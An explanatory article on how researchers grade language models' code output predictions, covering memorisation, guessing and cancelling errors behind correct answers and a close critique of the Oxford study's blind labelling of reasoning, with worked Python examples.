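# Sound reasoning or lucky guess: grading correct answers when language models predict what code outputs

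## Correct outputs and the ways a model can reach them

Output prediction tests how well a language model understands code. The model receives a short program and an input, and must state what the program returns without running it. In many studies, it also explains how the program gets from the input to that result. A grader can check the prediction by running the program and comparing the outputs, but marking the explanation takes judgement. The two marks can differ because a model can predict the right output while misdescribing what the program does.

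Predicting what code outputs does not require a language model, since an interpreter, the software that executes Python code, does it with little compute and without error. Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to their own test in *CRUXEval*. They answer that a good model of code should understand programs about as well as a strong programmer, who can easily follow a few simple lines. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, give two reasons for choosing the task: success at it correlates strongly with understanding what code does, and a machine can check the answers. The second reason is plainly true, but their own Oxford study casts doubt on the first.

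The task also helps readers check a model's explanations. Every step of a running program has a true value that anyone can look up, so a reader can find where an explanation goes wrong, as Gu and colleagues point out.

### Two collections of programs

Much of this research draws its programs from two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items used to compare models. CRUXEval consists of 800 Python functions between 3 and 13 lines long, each with one input and the matching output. Gu and colleagues repeatedly gave a model, Code Llama 34B, the name of one of 69 standard Python operations on text, lists or dictionaries and had it write a function using that operation, along with five inputs. This produced 102,000 functions. They filtered out any that were random, slow or heavy in arithmetic, to leave functions that a good programmer could work through in about a minute without notes, and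 drew 800 of the rest at random. Because of the arithmetic filter, a model that fails on one of these functions has usually lost track of the program rather than made a mistake in a long multiplication.

One benchmark item is a function that strips every "a" from the end of a string and then strips every "e". Given "xxxxaaee", it returns "xxxxaa", because the string ends in "e" and so the first step removes nothing. GPT-4 answered "xxxx", which is the result of doing the two steps in the reverse order. Over the whole benchmark, the 2023 version of GPT-4 predicted 63.4% of outputs correctly when it answered directly and 81.9% when it wrote out its reasoning first.

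The second benchmark, *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024), uses code that people wrote. It draws on contest problems for several coding tasks, including output prediction, which it calls "code execution". For this task, the researchers started with about 2,000 correct solutions that users had submitted to LeetCode, a programming contest website. They removed programs with too many steps or complicated numerical work, inspected the rest by hand, and kept 479 items from 85 problems. Each problem has a release date, so testers can select those released after a model's training data ended. Both benchmarks count an answer as correct if the interpreter finds it equal to what the program returns.

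Strong models have since come close to perfect scores on tests of this kind. Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, built a newer set of LeetCode solutions by similar rules. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, correctly predicted 99.8% of the outputs on problems that postdated its training data. Accuracy that high no longer separates strong models, so testers have to look for differences elsewhere, such as in the models' explanations.

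### What an explanation has to get right

Control flow is the order in which a program's lines run, including the branch it takes at each condition and the number of times each loop repeats. Data flow is the way values move through variables from the input to the output. An interpreter can record both while it runs the program, and that record is called the execution trace. A given program and input have only one trace, at least if nothing in the program is random. Written reasoning, which papers often call a chain of thought, is the text in which a model explains its prediction. It can be wrong about control flow or data flow. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025), a study of failed predictions, mentions models that misjudge the outcome of a condition, which is a control flow mistake, and models that apply the wrong update to a variable inside a loop, which is a data flow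 mistake. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska call reasoning sound if it gets both control flow and data flow right all the way from input to output.

A small function shows how a correct prediction and a false account can go together. To show models the answer format they want, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska use a function that adds up the even numbers in a list, with the list [1, 2, 3, 4] and the answer 6. Written out, such a function might look like this:

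```python
def sum_even(nums):
    total = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
    return total
```

The expression `n % 2` gives the remainder after division by 2, so the condition is true only for even numbers. The loop skips 1, adds 2, skips 3 and adds 4, which takes the total from 0 to 2 and then to 6.

Suppose a model writes that the loop adds every second item in the list. The second and fourth items are 2 and 4, so this explanation also gives 6. With the same numbers in the order [2, 4, 1, 3], the program still returns 6, but the model's explanation gives 4 + 3 = 7.

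| Pass through the loop | True total on [1, 2, 3, 4] | "Every second item" | True total on [2, 4, 1, 3] | "Every second item" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

On the first list, the false account gives the same running total as the true one at every pass, so checking the model's totals against the execution trace would turn up no errors. The mistake is in the stated reason for adding 2 and 4, and finding it requires either reading the condition or trying a different input.

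A test with one input per function, such as CRUXEval, can miss a model's wrong account of a program. The numbers 1 to 4 have 24 possible orders, and the program returns 6 for all of them. The "every second item" account gives 6 only when 2 and 4 are in the second and fourth places, which happens in 4 of the 24 orders. A model that used this account would score 100% on a test with only the list [1, 2, 3, 4] and about 17% on a test with all 24 orders.

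### Routes to a lucky correct answer

A correct prediction whose written reasoning is flawed or missing is a lucky correct answer. The even-numbers case shows one way this can happen. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), a study of physics solutions, names three ways to reach a right answer without a valid argument: a memorised item, a lucky guess, and an error whose effect cancels. All three also occur with programs, as do errors that never reach the output and answers given without reasoning.

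Memory is the best documented of these. Jain and colleagues found that a 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did much worse on LeetCode problems released after August 2023, just before the model came out, and they saw the same trend in the execution task. Several other models showed no comparable drop, which suggests that the later problems weren't simply harder. Yang and colleagues tested for memory more directly by taking common list functions, such as sorting and searching, and making one small edit to each, such as changing `<` to `<=`. They kept only edits that changed the output. DeepSeek-Coder 7B, a model from 2023, was right on 85.4% of the original programs and 31.6% of the edited ones. On the edited programs it gave the *unedited* program's output 55.5% of the time, because it recognised a familiar function and reported what that function usually does.

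GPT-4o had written those list functions for the experiment, so the older model probably remembered the general pattern, not the exact text. The newest reasoning models in the same experiment, which write long reasoning before they answer, gave the original output less often, at most 3% of the time. CRUXEval seems less exposed to memory. When Gu and colleagues replaced all the variable names with labels like x1 and x2, the accuracy of three Code Llama models at output prediction fell by only 2.0 to 2.4 percentage points. Recall also makes explanations harder to grade, because a model that remembered the answer may still add a sound account of the program that doesn't reveal the recall.

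Some programs' outputs are easy to guess because there are few possibilities. Many functions return True or False, so a random guess is right half the time. If a model follows the program on a share *s* of the items and guesses uniformly at random among *k* possible outputs on the rest, its accuracy is *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*. When *s* is 40% and there are two possible outputs, the model scores 70%, and three in seven of its correct answers are guesses. With ten possible outputs, it scores 46%, and about one in eight of its correct answers is a guess.

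Gu and colleagues print two CRUXEval items that each have only two possible results. GPT-4 got both wrong every time, even with written reasoning, while other models sometimes got them right. This isn't enough to conclude that the other models understood those programs better. Researchers have mostly dealt with this problem by avoiding such items. Yang and colleagues exclude True-or-False programs when they count how often a model falls back to the original program's output, because any wrong answer would match that output. Yeadon and colleagues used only questions that require an exact answer.

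Errors can also cancel. A model might claim that the condition in `sum_even` lets every number through and that the loop stops one item early. Both claims are false, but together they give 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, the correct output. A model can also repair an error silently, for example by writing 2 + 4 = 8 and then answering 6 without acknowledging the mistake. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for such repairs, which it calls "restoration errors", and found them only on questions the model had probably seen in training, where it may have remembered the answer. The questions included arithmetic word problems, so the result is only suggestive for code. No comparable count exists for pairs of errors that cancel by accident. These presumably become rarer as outputs become more varied, since two mistakes are unlikely to produce exactly the right long string.

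Sometimes the error does not affect the predicted output. It may concern a branch that does not run. One of Gu and colleagues' two-answer items tests whether a text ends in a given suffix, after a special line for the case where the suffix is empty. A model can be wrong about the empty case and still predict the result for the suffix "kG", because the special line never executes. Or the error may make no difference on any input. If a model writes that `sum_even` reads the list from right to left, it has the control flow backwards, but its prediction will be right for every list of whole numbers because the order of addition does not change the sum. Checking predictions on more lists would never catch this mistake, whereas a second list was enough to catch "every second item".

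A count of flawed explanations does not by itself separate harmless errors from serious ones. Yeadon and colleagues found an error in 24 of the 154 physics solutions that reached the right answer. They labelled the first false step in each solution rather than the step most responsible for the final answer, because they thought judgements about the latter were less reliable. A slip that changes nothing therefore gets the same label as a mistake that invalidates the argument.

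Finally, a model may give a correct answer without writing any reasoning to inspect, as GPT-4 did when it answered CRUXEval directly and got 63.4% right. It may still have tracked the program internally. One way to test this is to ask what happens during the run as well as what the program outputs, and *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM* (2025) criticises earlier benchmarks for omitting questions about the run. *CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on such questions. GPT-5, answering without written reasoning, scored 84.62% on outputs under a strict rule that gave credit for a problem only if every output was right across several equivalent versions of the program. It scored 18.96% on questions about intermediate values, which rose to 64.93% with written reasoning.

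Gao and colleagues call this pattern "superficial execution", and the gap is wide enough to take seriously. But the questions about intermediate values were separate prompts, so the answers do not show how the model reached any particular output. The question writers were also told to look for the most error-prone step in each run, which must have widened the gap somewhat.

### A guess and a mistaken account

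A mistaken account of the code implies outputs for other inputs, and anyone can check them. For example, "The loop adds every second item" implies 7 for [2, 4, 1, 3]. A guess implies nothing about the next input, and its chance of success depends mainly on how many outputs are possible. The two also tend to produce different results when the model is run repeatedly on the same item. Gu and colleagues ran GPT-4 ten times on each item, with written reasoning, and it failed all ten times on 54 items. A stable misreading would produce that pattern, while pure guessing among a handful of outputs would hardly do so. A stable misreading can also be right ten times out of ten on an input where the error doesn't affect the output. Repetition is not a perfect test, though, since a model that always says True when in doubt is also consistent.

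Researchers' labels often blur the difference between flawed reasoning and guessing. In their introduction, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska set out to determine whether correct predictions come from sound reasoning, flawed reasoning or "mere guesses", but their table of results combines the last two in a single row, "correct guesses based on flawed reasoning". There is a practical reason to merge them, since a rater sees only the text and a model that guessed can still write a fluent explanation afterwards. But readers can't tell from the merged figure how many of the correct answers came from flawed reasoning that would give wrong answers on a second input, and how many came from guesses that would be right or wrong at random.

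Either way, accuracy overstates what the model can do with inputs it has not seen. The drop from 85.4% to 31.6% in Yang and colleagues' experiment shows how large the overstatement could be for an older model on familiar programs.

Explanations also matter because people use them. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska write that developers use AI coding tools widely and often blindly. The study they cite for this is about insecure code suggestions, so it is better evidence of trust in generated code than of trust in explanations, for which there is little direct evidence. Still, a programmer who reads that `sum_even` adds every second item will conclude that the order of the list matters, and may write the next piece of code accordingly. The correct prediction of 6 doesn't prevent that mistake, and the programmer could have got the 6 by running the code.

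## The Oxford study: three blind labels for every correct prediction

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska had experts read the explanation behind every correct prediction on one benchmark and label it sound or flawed. Their first version, posted on 15 May 2025, covered six models and reported that up to 61% of a model's correct predictions came from flawed reasoning. An enlarged version in 2026 covers nine models and describes the labelling more fully. In the other half of the study, they made small edits to the programs and asked the models again.

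### From prompt to label

The labelled items are the 479 contest programs from LiveCodeBench. A model receives each program as a Python function followed by an unfinished assertion, a line stating what a call to the function equals. For the even-numbers function, this line would be `assert sum_even([1, 2, 3, 4]) == ???`. The model is instructed to simulate the execution, replace the question marks with a value, and explain its reasoning in at most 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The prompt includes one example that shows the answer format but has no explanation, so the level of detail is left to each model.

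Software then compares the value with the true output and ends the exchange if they match. If they differ, the model gets a message that begins "Your previous output prediction was INCORRECT! Try again." The message repeats the instructions but doesn't give the right value or point to the mistake. This continues until the model gets the output right, runs out of time or completes five rounds. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska write that by then a model is typically stuck on the same wrong answer. Two of the models, Mistral and SemCoder, do not support a second exchange, so they had one attempt per program.

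Only correct predictions go on to the raters. The 2026 version defines sound reasoning in terms of control flow and data flow, whereas the 2025 text used the phrase "logically sound" without defining it. Each correct prediction ends up in one of three classes:

- correct at the first attempt, with sound reasoning;
- correct after feedback, with sound reasoning;
- a correct guess based on flawed reasoning, at whichever attempt it came.

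The number of attempts was recorded, so the raters judged only whether the reasoning was sound. They did not know which model had written the text. Each response received three independent labels, and Orvalho and Kwiatkowska write that disagreements were "subsequently resolved".

Hiding the model's name guards against bias, since a rater who expects little of a small model may read its explanation harshly and forgive the same wording from a famous one. The protection is probably incomplete, because models have recognisable habits. SemCoder, for example, cites line numbers as it goes through a program, and a rater could learn to spot that after a few dozen replies. Raters who knew the study's design also knew that every answer they saw was correct.

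### Results for nine models

The table gives the 2026 results, with lucky correct answers shown as a share of each model's correct predictions, as Orvalho and Kwiatkowska report them. The last two columns and the accuracy for Qwen2.5-Coder were calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Correct (% of 479 programs) | Lucky (% of correct) | Lucky (number) | Correct and sound (% of 479) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
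| Gemini 3 | 100.0 | 0.2 | 1 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 97.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | about 63 | 10.3 | 31 | about 56 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 50.5 | 3.0 | 7 | 49.1 |
| SemCoder | 48.0 | 16.1 | 37 | 40.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 38.6 | 55.1 | 102 | 17.3 |
| GraniteCode | 34.9 | 43.1 | 72 | 19.8 |
| CodeGemma | 33.2 | 44.7 | 71 | 18.4 |
| Mistral | 32.6 | 50.0 | 78 | 16.3 |

Llama 3.2, a small general-purpose model from Meta, correctly predicted the outputs of 185 of the 479 programs (38.6%). The raters found flawed reasoning behind 102 of those predictions (55.1%). That leaves 83 programs, or 17.3% of the 479, with both a correct prediction and sound reasoning. Llama ranks above GraniteCode and CodeGemma, two models built for code by IBM and Google, on accuracy alone, but below both when only correct predictions with sound reasoning are counted.

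The new order among those three models depends on a few labels. GraniteCode has 95 correct and sound predictions, CodeGemma 88 and Llama 83, so if the raters had passed six more of Llama's explanations, it would have overtaken CodeGemma. Changing a few labels would not bring any of the three close to SemCoder, which has 193.

The rates for all nine models imply about 2,385 correct predictions. With three labels each, that makes about 7,150 labels. If each label took two minutes, which is a guess, the raters would have needed almost 240 hours in total. About 400 of the correct predictions, or 17%, were lucky. That average depends heavily on which models are included, because GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 made 946 of the correct predictions, only two of which were lucky. Among the other seven models, the share was about 28%.

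For each of the two newest models, 0.2% is a single response. A model with a true rate of 1% would produce at most one lucky answer among 479 about one time in twenty, so the figure shows that such answers are rare but not exactly how rare. The rates for the smaller models are also uncertain. Llama's 55.1% is based on 185 correct predictions, which gives a margin of roughly seven percentage points either way, and Mistral's 50.0% is well within that range. The true margins are wider than this simple calculation suggests, because the 479 items come from only 85 contest problems, and a model that misunderstands one solution may also misunderstand another solution to the same problem.

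More accurate models generally had fewer lucky answers, but there were exceptions. SemCoder and Qwen3-Coder predicted similar numbers of outputs correctly, 230 and 242, but the raters rejected 37 of SemCoder's explanations and about seven of Qwen3-Coder's. Qwen3-Coder also got fewer outputs right than its predecessor, Qwen2.5-Coder, yet had a lower share of lucky answers. The abstract of the 2026 version gives the range for this share as "between 10% and 50%", which leaves out Qwen3-Coder's 3.0%.

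Orvalho and Kwiatkowska suggest that SemCoder does well for its size because its developers trained it to describe a program's execution step by step. The results fit this explanation: SemCoder, CodeGemma and Mistral each have 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but SemCoder's lucky share is about a third of the other two models' shares. However, the models differ in many other ways, and the study doesn't include a version of SemCoder without that training for comparison.

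All these rates cover only explanations of correct predictions. Nobody labelled the explanations of wrong predictions, so a model that followed a program correctly for thirty steps and made a mistake on the last one gets no credit. The last column of the table therefore counts only complete successes, and a model may understand parts of many more programs than that column suggests.

### How feedback changes the scores

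The accuracy figures are higher than they would be in a single-attempt test, because seven of the nine models could try again after a mistake. If a function returns True or False, a model told that True is wrong can switch to False without looking at the code. With ten equally likely outputs, a guesser who never repeats an answer has a 10% chance of being right on one attempt and a 50% chance over five.

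The published classes do not show how many of the models' predictions were right the first time, because the lucky class combines all attempts. They do set limits on that number, which is lowest if every lucky answer came after feedback and highest if every one came at the first attempt. The table below gives both limits for the six models with feedback in *From Brittle LLM Code Reasoning to MaxSAT-Based Verified Repairs* (Orvalho, 2026), a talk that gives the same label results as the paper but leaves out Qwen2.5-Coder.

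| Model | Sound at first attempt (% of correct) | Sound after feedback (% of correct) | Final accuracy (%) | Possible first-attempt accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 99.8 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 to 100.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.2 | 8.6 | 97.5 | 88.9 to 89.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 95.4 | 1.6 | 50.5 | 48.2 to 49.7 |
| CodeGemma | 51.6 | 3.8 | 33.2 | 17.1 to 31.9 |
| Llama 3.2 | 25.9 | 18.9 | 38.6 | 10.0 to 31.3 |
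| GraniteCode | 43.1 | 13.8 | 34.9 | 15.0 to 30.1 |

GPT-5.2 got 40 programs right only after being told that its previous answer was wrong, so its accuracy on a single attempt was about 89%. Mistral ranks last in final accuracy, at 32.6%, but it had only one attempt per program. CodeGemma, Llama and GraniteCode got at most 31.9%, 31.3% and 30.1% right on their first attempts, so Mistral would have ranked above all three if every model had had one attempt.

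Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that feedback helps models reach correct predictions with sound reasoning. Llama did so on 35 programs, compared with 48 on which it was correct with sound reasoning on the first attempt. The raters judged the later explanations sound, which counts against the idea that the models merely switched answers. However, the study lacks a comparison with a neutral request to try again, so it can't separate the effect of rereading the program from that of having one wrong answer ruled out.

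The loop stops as soon as the output is right, regardless of the explanation, so feedback never prompts a model to repair the reasoning behind a lucky answer. It can only add correct answers, whether sound or lucky. In the 2025 version, 16.1% of SemCoder's correct predictions were lucky, against 12.8% of Qwen2.5-Coder's. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska think the difference may come from SemCoder's inability to use feedback. Had Qwen2.5-Coder received no feedback, it would have lost the 26 sound answers it gave after feedback, and its lucky share would have been at most 38 out of 271, or 14.0%. Feedback can therefore explain at most 1.2 of the 3.3 percentage points between the two models, and less if some of Qwen2.5-Coder's lucky answers also came after feedback.

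### Programs the models may have seen

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska caution readers about their strongest results. Qwen3-Coder, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 came out after LiveCodeBench, so their training data may have included its programs and answers. The researchers describe the other six models as older than the benchmark.

The dates do not support that for all six. Jain and colleagues first posted LiveCodeBench in March 2024. The papers that Orvalho and Kwiatkowska cite for GraniteCode, CodeGemma, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Coder appeared between May and September of that year. Training data usually ends some months before a model's paper appears, so the training data for some of these four may still predate the benchmark. Mistral, whose paper appeared in October 2023, clearly predates it. Even an older model's training data could have included some of the programs, because LeetCode users had written them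 before Jain and colleagues collected them.

Exposure could affect the labels as well as the accuracy, because people write explanations of popular contest problems, and a model can learn and repeat them. In Orvalho's talk, Gemini 3 scores 100% on LiveCodeBench and 76.8% on the short functions of CRUXEval, which hints at exposure. The gap is weak evidence of memorisation because CRUXEval was also public and its functions test different skills.

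No labels exist for CRUXEval, though they might have helped. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska explained in 2025 that annotating its 800 programs would take too much effort. Their six models made about 1,840 correct predictions on CRUXEval, about 50% more than the 1,225 on LiveCodeBench.

### Changes between the two versions

Six models appear in both versions. The lucky share fell from 60.9% to 55.1% for Llama and from 51.35% to 44.7% for CodeGemma, and it moved by less than three percentage points for the other four. The 51.35% figure comes from Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's slides for a talk scheduled for the day they posted the paper.

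| Model | Lucky, 2025 | Lucky, 2026 | Sound, 2025 | Sound, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 120 | 102 | 77 | 83 |
| CodeGemma | 95 | 71 | 90 | 88 |
| Mistral | 76 | 78 | 77 | 78 |
| GraniteCode | 69 | 72 | 94 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 38 | 31 | 259 | about 269 |
| SemCoder | 37 | 37 | 193 | 193 |

CodeGemma made 26 fewer correct predictions in 2026 than in 2025. Lucky predictions accounted for 24 of the drop, while sound ones fell only from 90 to 88. One would expect something like this if the models had been rerun, since a correct prediction based on a misreading should recur less often than one based on following the program. But the sound predictions may not concern the same programs in both years, and raters who applied a different standard could also have shifted the numbers.

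The time limit also rose, from 90 seconds in 2025 to five minutes in the 2026 paper. A longer limit should give a model more chances to answer, so it does not explain why CodeGemma and Llama got fewer outputs right. Orvalho's slides from May 2026 list the old 90-second limit with the new label results, perhaps because nobody updated the slide. Both the slides and the paper give GPT-5.2's accuracy as 97.5% beside the labels and 97.1% in the table of edited programs, a difference of two programs.

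The account of the labelling changed most. The 2025 text calls it a "manual expert evaluation", and neither the text nor the slides from that day mention blinding or three labels per response. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska may have used the full procedure from the start and described it only later, or they may have introduced it for the second version. SemCoder's results are identical in both versions, down to the single response. In 2025 it ran at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words, so a rerun would probably have produced much the same replies. If new raters then labelled those replies from scratch, they found exactly the same number of flawed explanations, 37. It seems at least as likely that the old labels were reused, in which case readers need to know whether those labels were already assigned blind, with three per response.

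### What remains unpublished

The 2026 paper does not state how many raters took part or who they were. If three different people read each response, at least one was not an author, since the paper has only two authors. Raters who had helped design the study could have expected flawed reasoning to be common, and hiding the model's name would not remove that expectation.

The written rules for raters are also missing, and they could matter more than who the raters were. The definition of soundness leaves room for dispute over short explanations. Suppose a model writes of `sum_even`: "The function adds the even numbers, 2 and 4, which gives 6." This is true, but it doesn't mention the loop or how the condition affects 1 and 3. A strict rater would fail it for not describing the control flow from input to output, while a lenient rater would pass it. Because the prompt sets a maximum length and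 no minimum, a strict rule would penalise models that write briefly, and some of Mistral's 78 lucky answers could be short explanations like this one. Raters could also disagree about harmless errors, such as a false remark about a branch that never runs.

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska don't report how often the three raters agreed, either as a plain percentage of matching labels or as kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Such figures would show whether the raters understood soundness the same way. Using three labels considerably reduces random mistakes. If each rater mislabels one reply in ten and the mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ of cases, or 2.8%. But a majority vote doesn't correct mistakes that the raters share. All three might check the running totals and miss a false reason for them, which could easily happen with the claim that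 `sum_even` adds every second item.

Raters rejected only two of the 946 correct replies from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, so they can hardly have rejected sound explanations often, at least when the explanations were as complete as those models tend to write. The results don't show how often raters accepted flawed explanations. The high rejection rates for the smaller models could therefore be too low if raters missed errors, or too high if they treated brevity as a flaw.

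The paper also does not explain its adjudication, the step that turns conflicting labels into a final one. With three raters and two possible labels, a majority vote would settle every case. The word "resolved" may refer to such a vote, or it may mean that the raters discussed each conflict until they agreed. Discussion can correct an oversight if one rater points out a false step the others missed, but it can also let the most confident person decide, which makes the final label less independent than the original three.

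Publishing the individual labels would answer most of these questions. Other researchers could calculate agreement for each model, count how often the final label overruled a majority, and compare the two versions program by program. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska promised in the 2025 text that the code and datasets would appear on GitHub, but the 2026 paper has no link to a repository. Outsiders can inspect only the few labelled replies printed as examples.

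## The Oxford study's printed examples checked against the programs

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska print seven labelled replies in full, six in an appendix of what they call "representative examples" and one in the example that opens the paper. All seven end in the correct output. The programs are short and the inputs tiny, so readers can check each explanation against the program by hand. This check supports five of the labels. The other two replies, both second attempts, are labelled sound although their explanations each contain a false statement about the run.

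### Three models on one call

Three of the replies concern `isAcronym`, a function that joins the first letters of a list of words and checks whether the result equals a given string:

```python
def isAcronym(words, s):
    return s == "".join([w[0] for w in words])
```

The call is `isAcronym(['an', 'apple'], 'a')`. The first letters of the two words join to "aa", which does not equal "a", so the function returns False. Mistral received a version that builds the string in a loop and also returns False.

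Mistral predicted False and gave as its reason that "the first letter of 'apple' is not 'a'". The raters were right to label this flawed, although the preceding sentence in Mistral's answer correctly describes the function as joining first letters. The false statement could not have changed the output, because two words always give two letters, and a two-letter string never equals "a".

CodeGemma also predicted False, with a much worse explanation. According to the explanation, the function checks whether each word begins with the first letter of the acronym, and the acronym is "an apple". The reason given for False is that each word begins with "a", "but the first letter of the string is "a"". A function that worked this way would return True, so the explanation contradicts the prediction. The raters rightly labelled it flawed.

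GraniteCode first answered True, saying that the first letters of the words are "a". After being told this was incorrect, it answered False, and the raters labelled the new explanation sound. The new explanation repeats the old one almost word for word. It changes True to False and "is an acronym" to "is not an acronym", and the only other change is that it gives the first letters of the two words as "an", when they are actually "aa".

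That is a data flow error about the one value that the function computes before the final comparison. GraniteCode's explanation is therefore flawed under the study's definition of soundness.

It is also very close to the explanation from Mistral that the raters rejected. Both models get the joined letters wrong, and both errors leave the output alone. A second call, with "aa" in place of "a", shows what each account would predict if it were taken literally:

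| Account | Result for `s = 'a'` | Result for `s = 'aa'` |
|---|---|---|
| The program itself | False | True |
| GraniteCode: the first letters are "an" | False | False |
| Mistral: "apple" does not begin with "a" | False | False |
| CodeGemma: each word begins with the string's first letter | True | True |

The accounts from GraniteCode and Mistral are right about the first call and wrong about the second in exactly the same way, but they have opposite labels.

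This call may also have been in the models' training data. The public LeetCode page for the contest problem, *Check if a String Is an Acronym of Words*, gives the same words and string as its second example, with the answer false. GraniteCode's first answer suggests that it had not memorized this example. CodeGemma gave the correct answer with an explanation that supports the opposite one, which might come from memorization but could equally come from a guess between two options.

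### Six points counted as seven

The other doubtful label belongs to Llama 3.2. Its program counts the whole-number points on a line that a set of parked cars covers:

```python
def numberOfPoints(nums):
    c = set()                           # a set keeps each number once
    for start, end in nums:             # one car at a time
        for i in range(start, end + 1): # every point it covers
            c.add(i)
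    return len(c)                       # how many different points
```

In Python, `range` stops just before its second number, so the `+ 1` makes the loop include the car's last point. For the input `[[1, 3], [5, 8]]`, the first car adds 1, 2 and 3 and the second adds 5, 6, 7 and 8, so the function returns 7.

Llama first answered 8, with an explanation that described both loops correctly but miscounted. On the second attempt it answered 7, keeping most of the old explanation and adding that the first car's range "includes the point 1 and 2" while the second car covers 5, 6, 7 and 8. Those are six points, but the next sentence gives the total as seven.

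The points Llama lists do not add up to its stated total of 7. The range from 1 to 3 does include 1 and 2, as Llama says, and Llama's text doesn't exclude 3. But the second range appears in full, and "However" introduces the two lists as the reason for a lower count. Llama seems to have started from the rejected 8 and removed a point to arrive at 7, though this is conjecture.

In both of these retries, the model reused an explanation that had led to a wrong answer and made one substantive change to fit the new answer. Both changes were false. Except for the final count, Llama's rejected first explanation describes the data flow better than the accepted second one.

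### Replies that follow the run

SemCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder both worked on a function that collects `n` different positive whole numbers, no two of which add up to `target`, and returns their sum:

```python
def minimumPossibleSum(n, target):
    i = 1
    arr = {1}                     # the set starts with one number
    while len(arr) < n:           # until there are n numbers
        i += 1
        if target - i not in arr: # skip i if its partner is there
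            arr.add(i)
    return sum(arr)
```

With `n = 1` and `target = 1`, the set already has enough numbers. The loop condition is 1 < 1, which is false, so the loop never runs and the function returns 1.

SemCoder got this right at the first attempt. It gives the starting values, evaluates the loop condition correctly, notes that the loop does not execute and returns the sum of the set. The raters labelled the reasoning sound, and it is sound for this run. But its opening sentence wrongly describes the function as adding up the first `n` positive integers no larger than `target`. For `n = 2` and `target = 3`, that would give 1 + 2 = 3. The program skips 2, because 1 and 2 add up to the target, so it adds 3 instead and returns 4.

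SemCoder's line numbers are slightly off as well. In the numbered listing on Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's slides from May 2025, the return statement is on line 8, but SemCoder places it on line 7. Line 7 adds a number to the set and never runs here. The words beside the number make it clear that SemCoder means the return statement, though a very literal rater could call this a control flow error.

Qwen2.5-Coder first let the loop run once and answered 3. In the paper's version of its second reply, the loop "does not run" because 1 < 1 is false, and the sum is 1. That explanation deserves its label. But the May 2025 slides print the same reply with the words "The loop runs once because", followed by the same false condition. Orvalho's slides from 2026 have "does not run". Perhaps someone made a copying mistake in the first set of slides and fixed it later. If the model did write "runs once",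 the paper's version omits a contradiction that a rater should have seen. Publishing the raw replies would show which wording the model used.

The last reply, from GPT-5.2, is about a program that takes a list of numbers, multiplies the numbers in every non-empty group and returns the largest product. For the input [-4, -5, -4], the single numbers are all negative, the pairs give 20, 16 and 20, and all three numbers give -80, so the function returns 20. LeetCode publishes the same answer for this example in *Maximum Strength of a Group*.

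GPT-5.2 first answered 80, although its explanation correctly calculated the product of all three numbers as -80. After feedback it answered 20, explaining that the largest product of a pair was 20 and that the product of all three was -80. The "sound" label is correct. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska present this as a model revising its reasoning after a mistake, but the first explanation already included the product that should have ruled out 80, so the feedback corrected the answer more than the reasoning.

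### Rules for the doubtful cases

All seven labels are correct under a lenient rule, in which the rater corrects each false statement and passes the reply if the rest then holds together. Changing "an" to "aa" leaves no fault in GraniteCode's explanation, and adding 3 to Llama's list gives seven points. Mistral's explanation still fails, since the corrected version would claim that the words don't form the acronym "a" because "apple" begins with "a".

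| Reply | Published label | False statement about this run | Explanation holds after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemCoder | Sound | None, apart from line numbers | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, retry | Sound | None in the paper's version | Yes |
| Llama 3.2, retry | Sound | The first range contains only 1 and 2 | Yes |
| GraniteCode, retry | Sound | The first letters are "an" | Yes |
| GPT-5.2, retry | Sound | None | Yes |
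| CodeGemma | Flawed | The acronym is "an apple" | No |
| Mistral | Flawed | "apple" does not begin with "a" | No |

The raters may have worked roughly like this, but oversight is just as plausible, since "an" looks natural beside the word "an" and few people count a list of points when the total below it is correct.

The lenient rule is a problem because the rater ends up doing the model's work. `isAcronym` does almost nothing except join the first letters, so a rater who replaces "an" with "aa" has executed the program for GraniteCode. Llama's description of the loops had already led to 8 once. The "However" sentence is the only reason given for 7 in the retry, so a rater who corrects that sentence has done the counting for Llama.

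The published definition implies a stricter rule, under which a false statement about a value or a branch in this run makes the reasoning flawed, even if the output would have been the same without it. The raters read only correct predictions, so no error they found had made the predicted output wrong. If they excused errors for that reason, they would have to pass Mistral's explanation too, and few explanations would count as flawed.

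Errors about things outside the run shouldn't change the label, because the definition covers only the path from the input to the output. An explanation might misdescribe a branch that this input never reaches or, as SemCoder's does, the general purpose of the function. These errors still matter to a programmer who reads only the explanation's first sentence. Raters could mark the account of the run separately from any general description of the function, in which case SemCoder's explanation would pass only on its account of the run.

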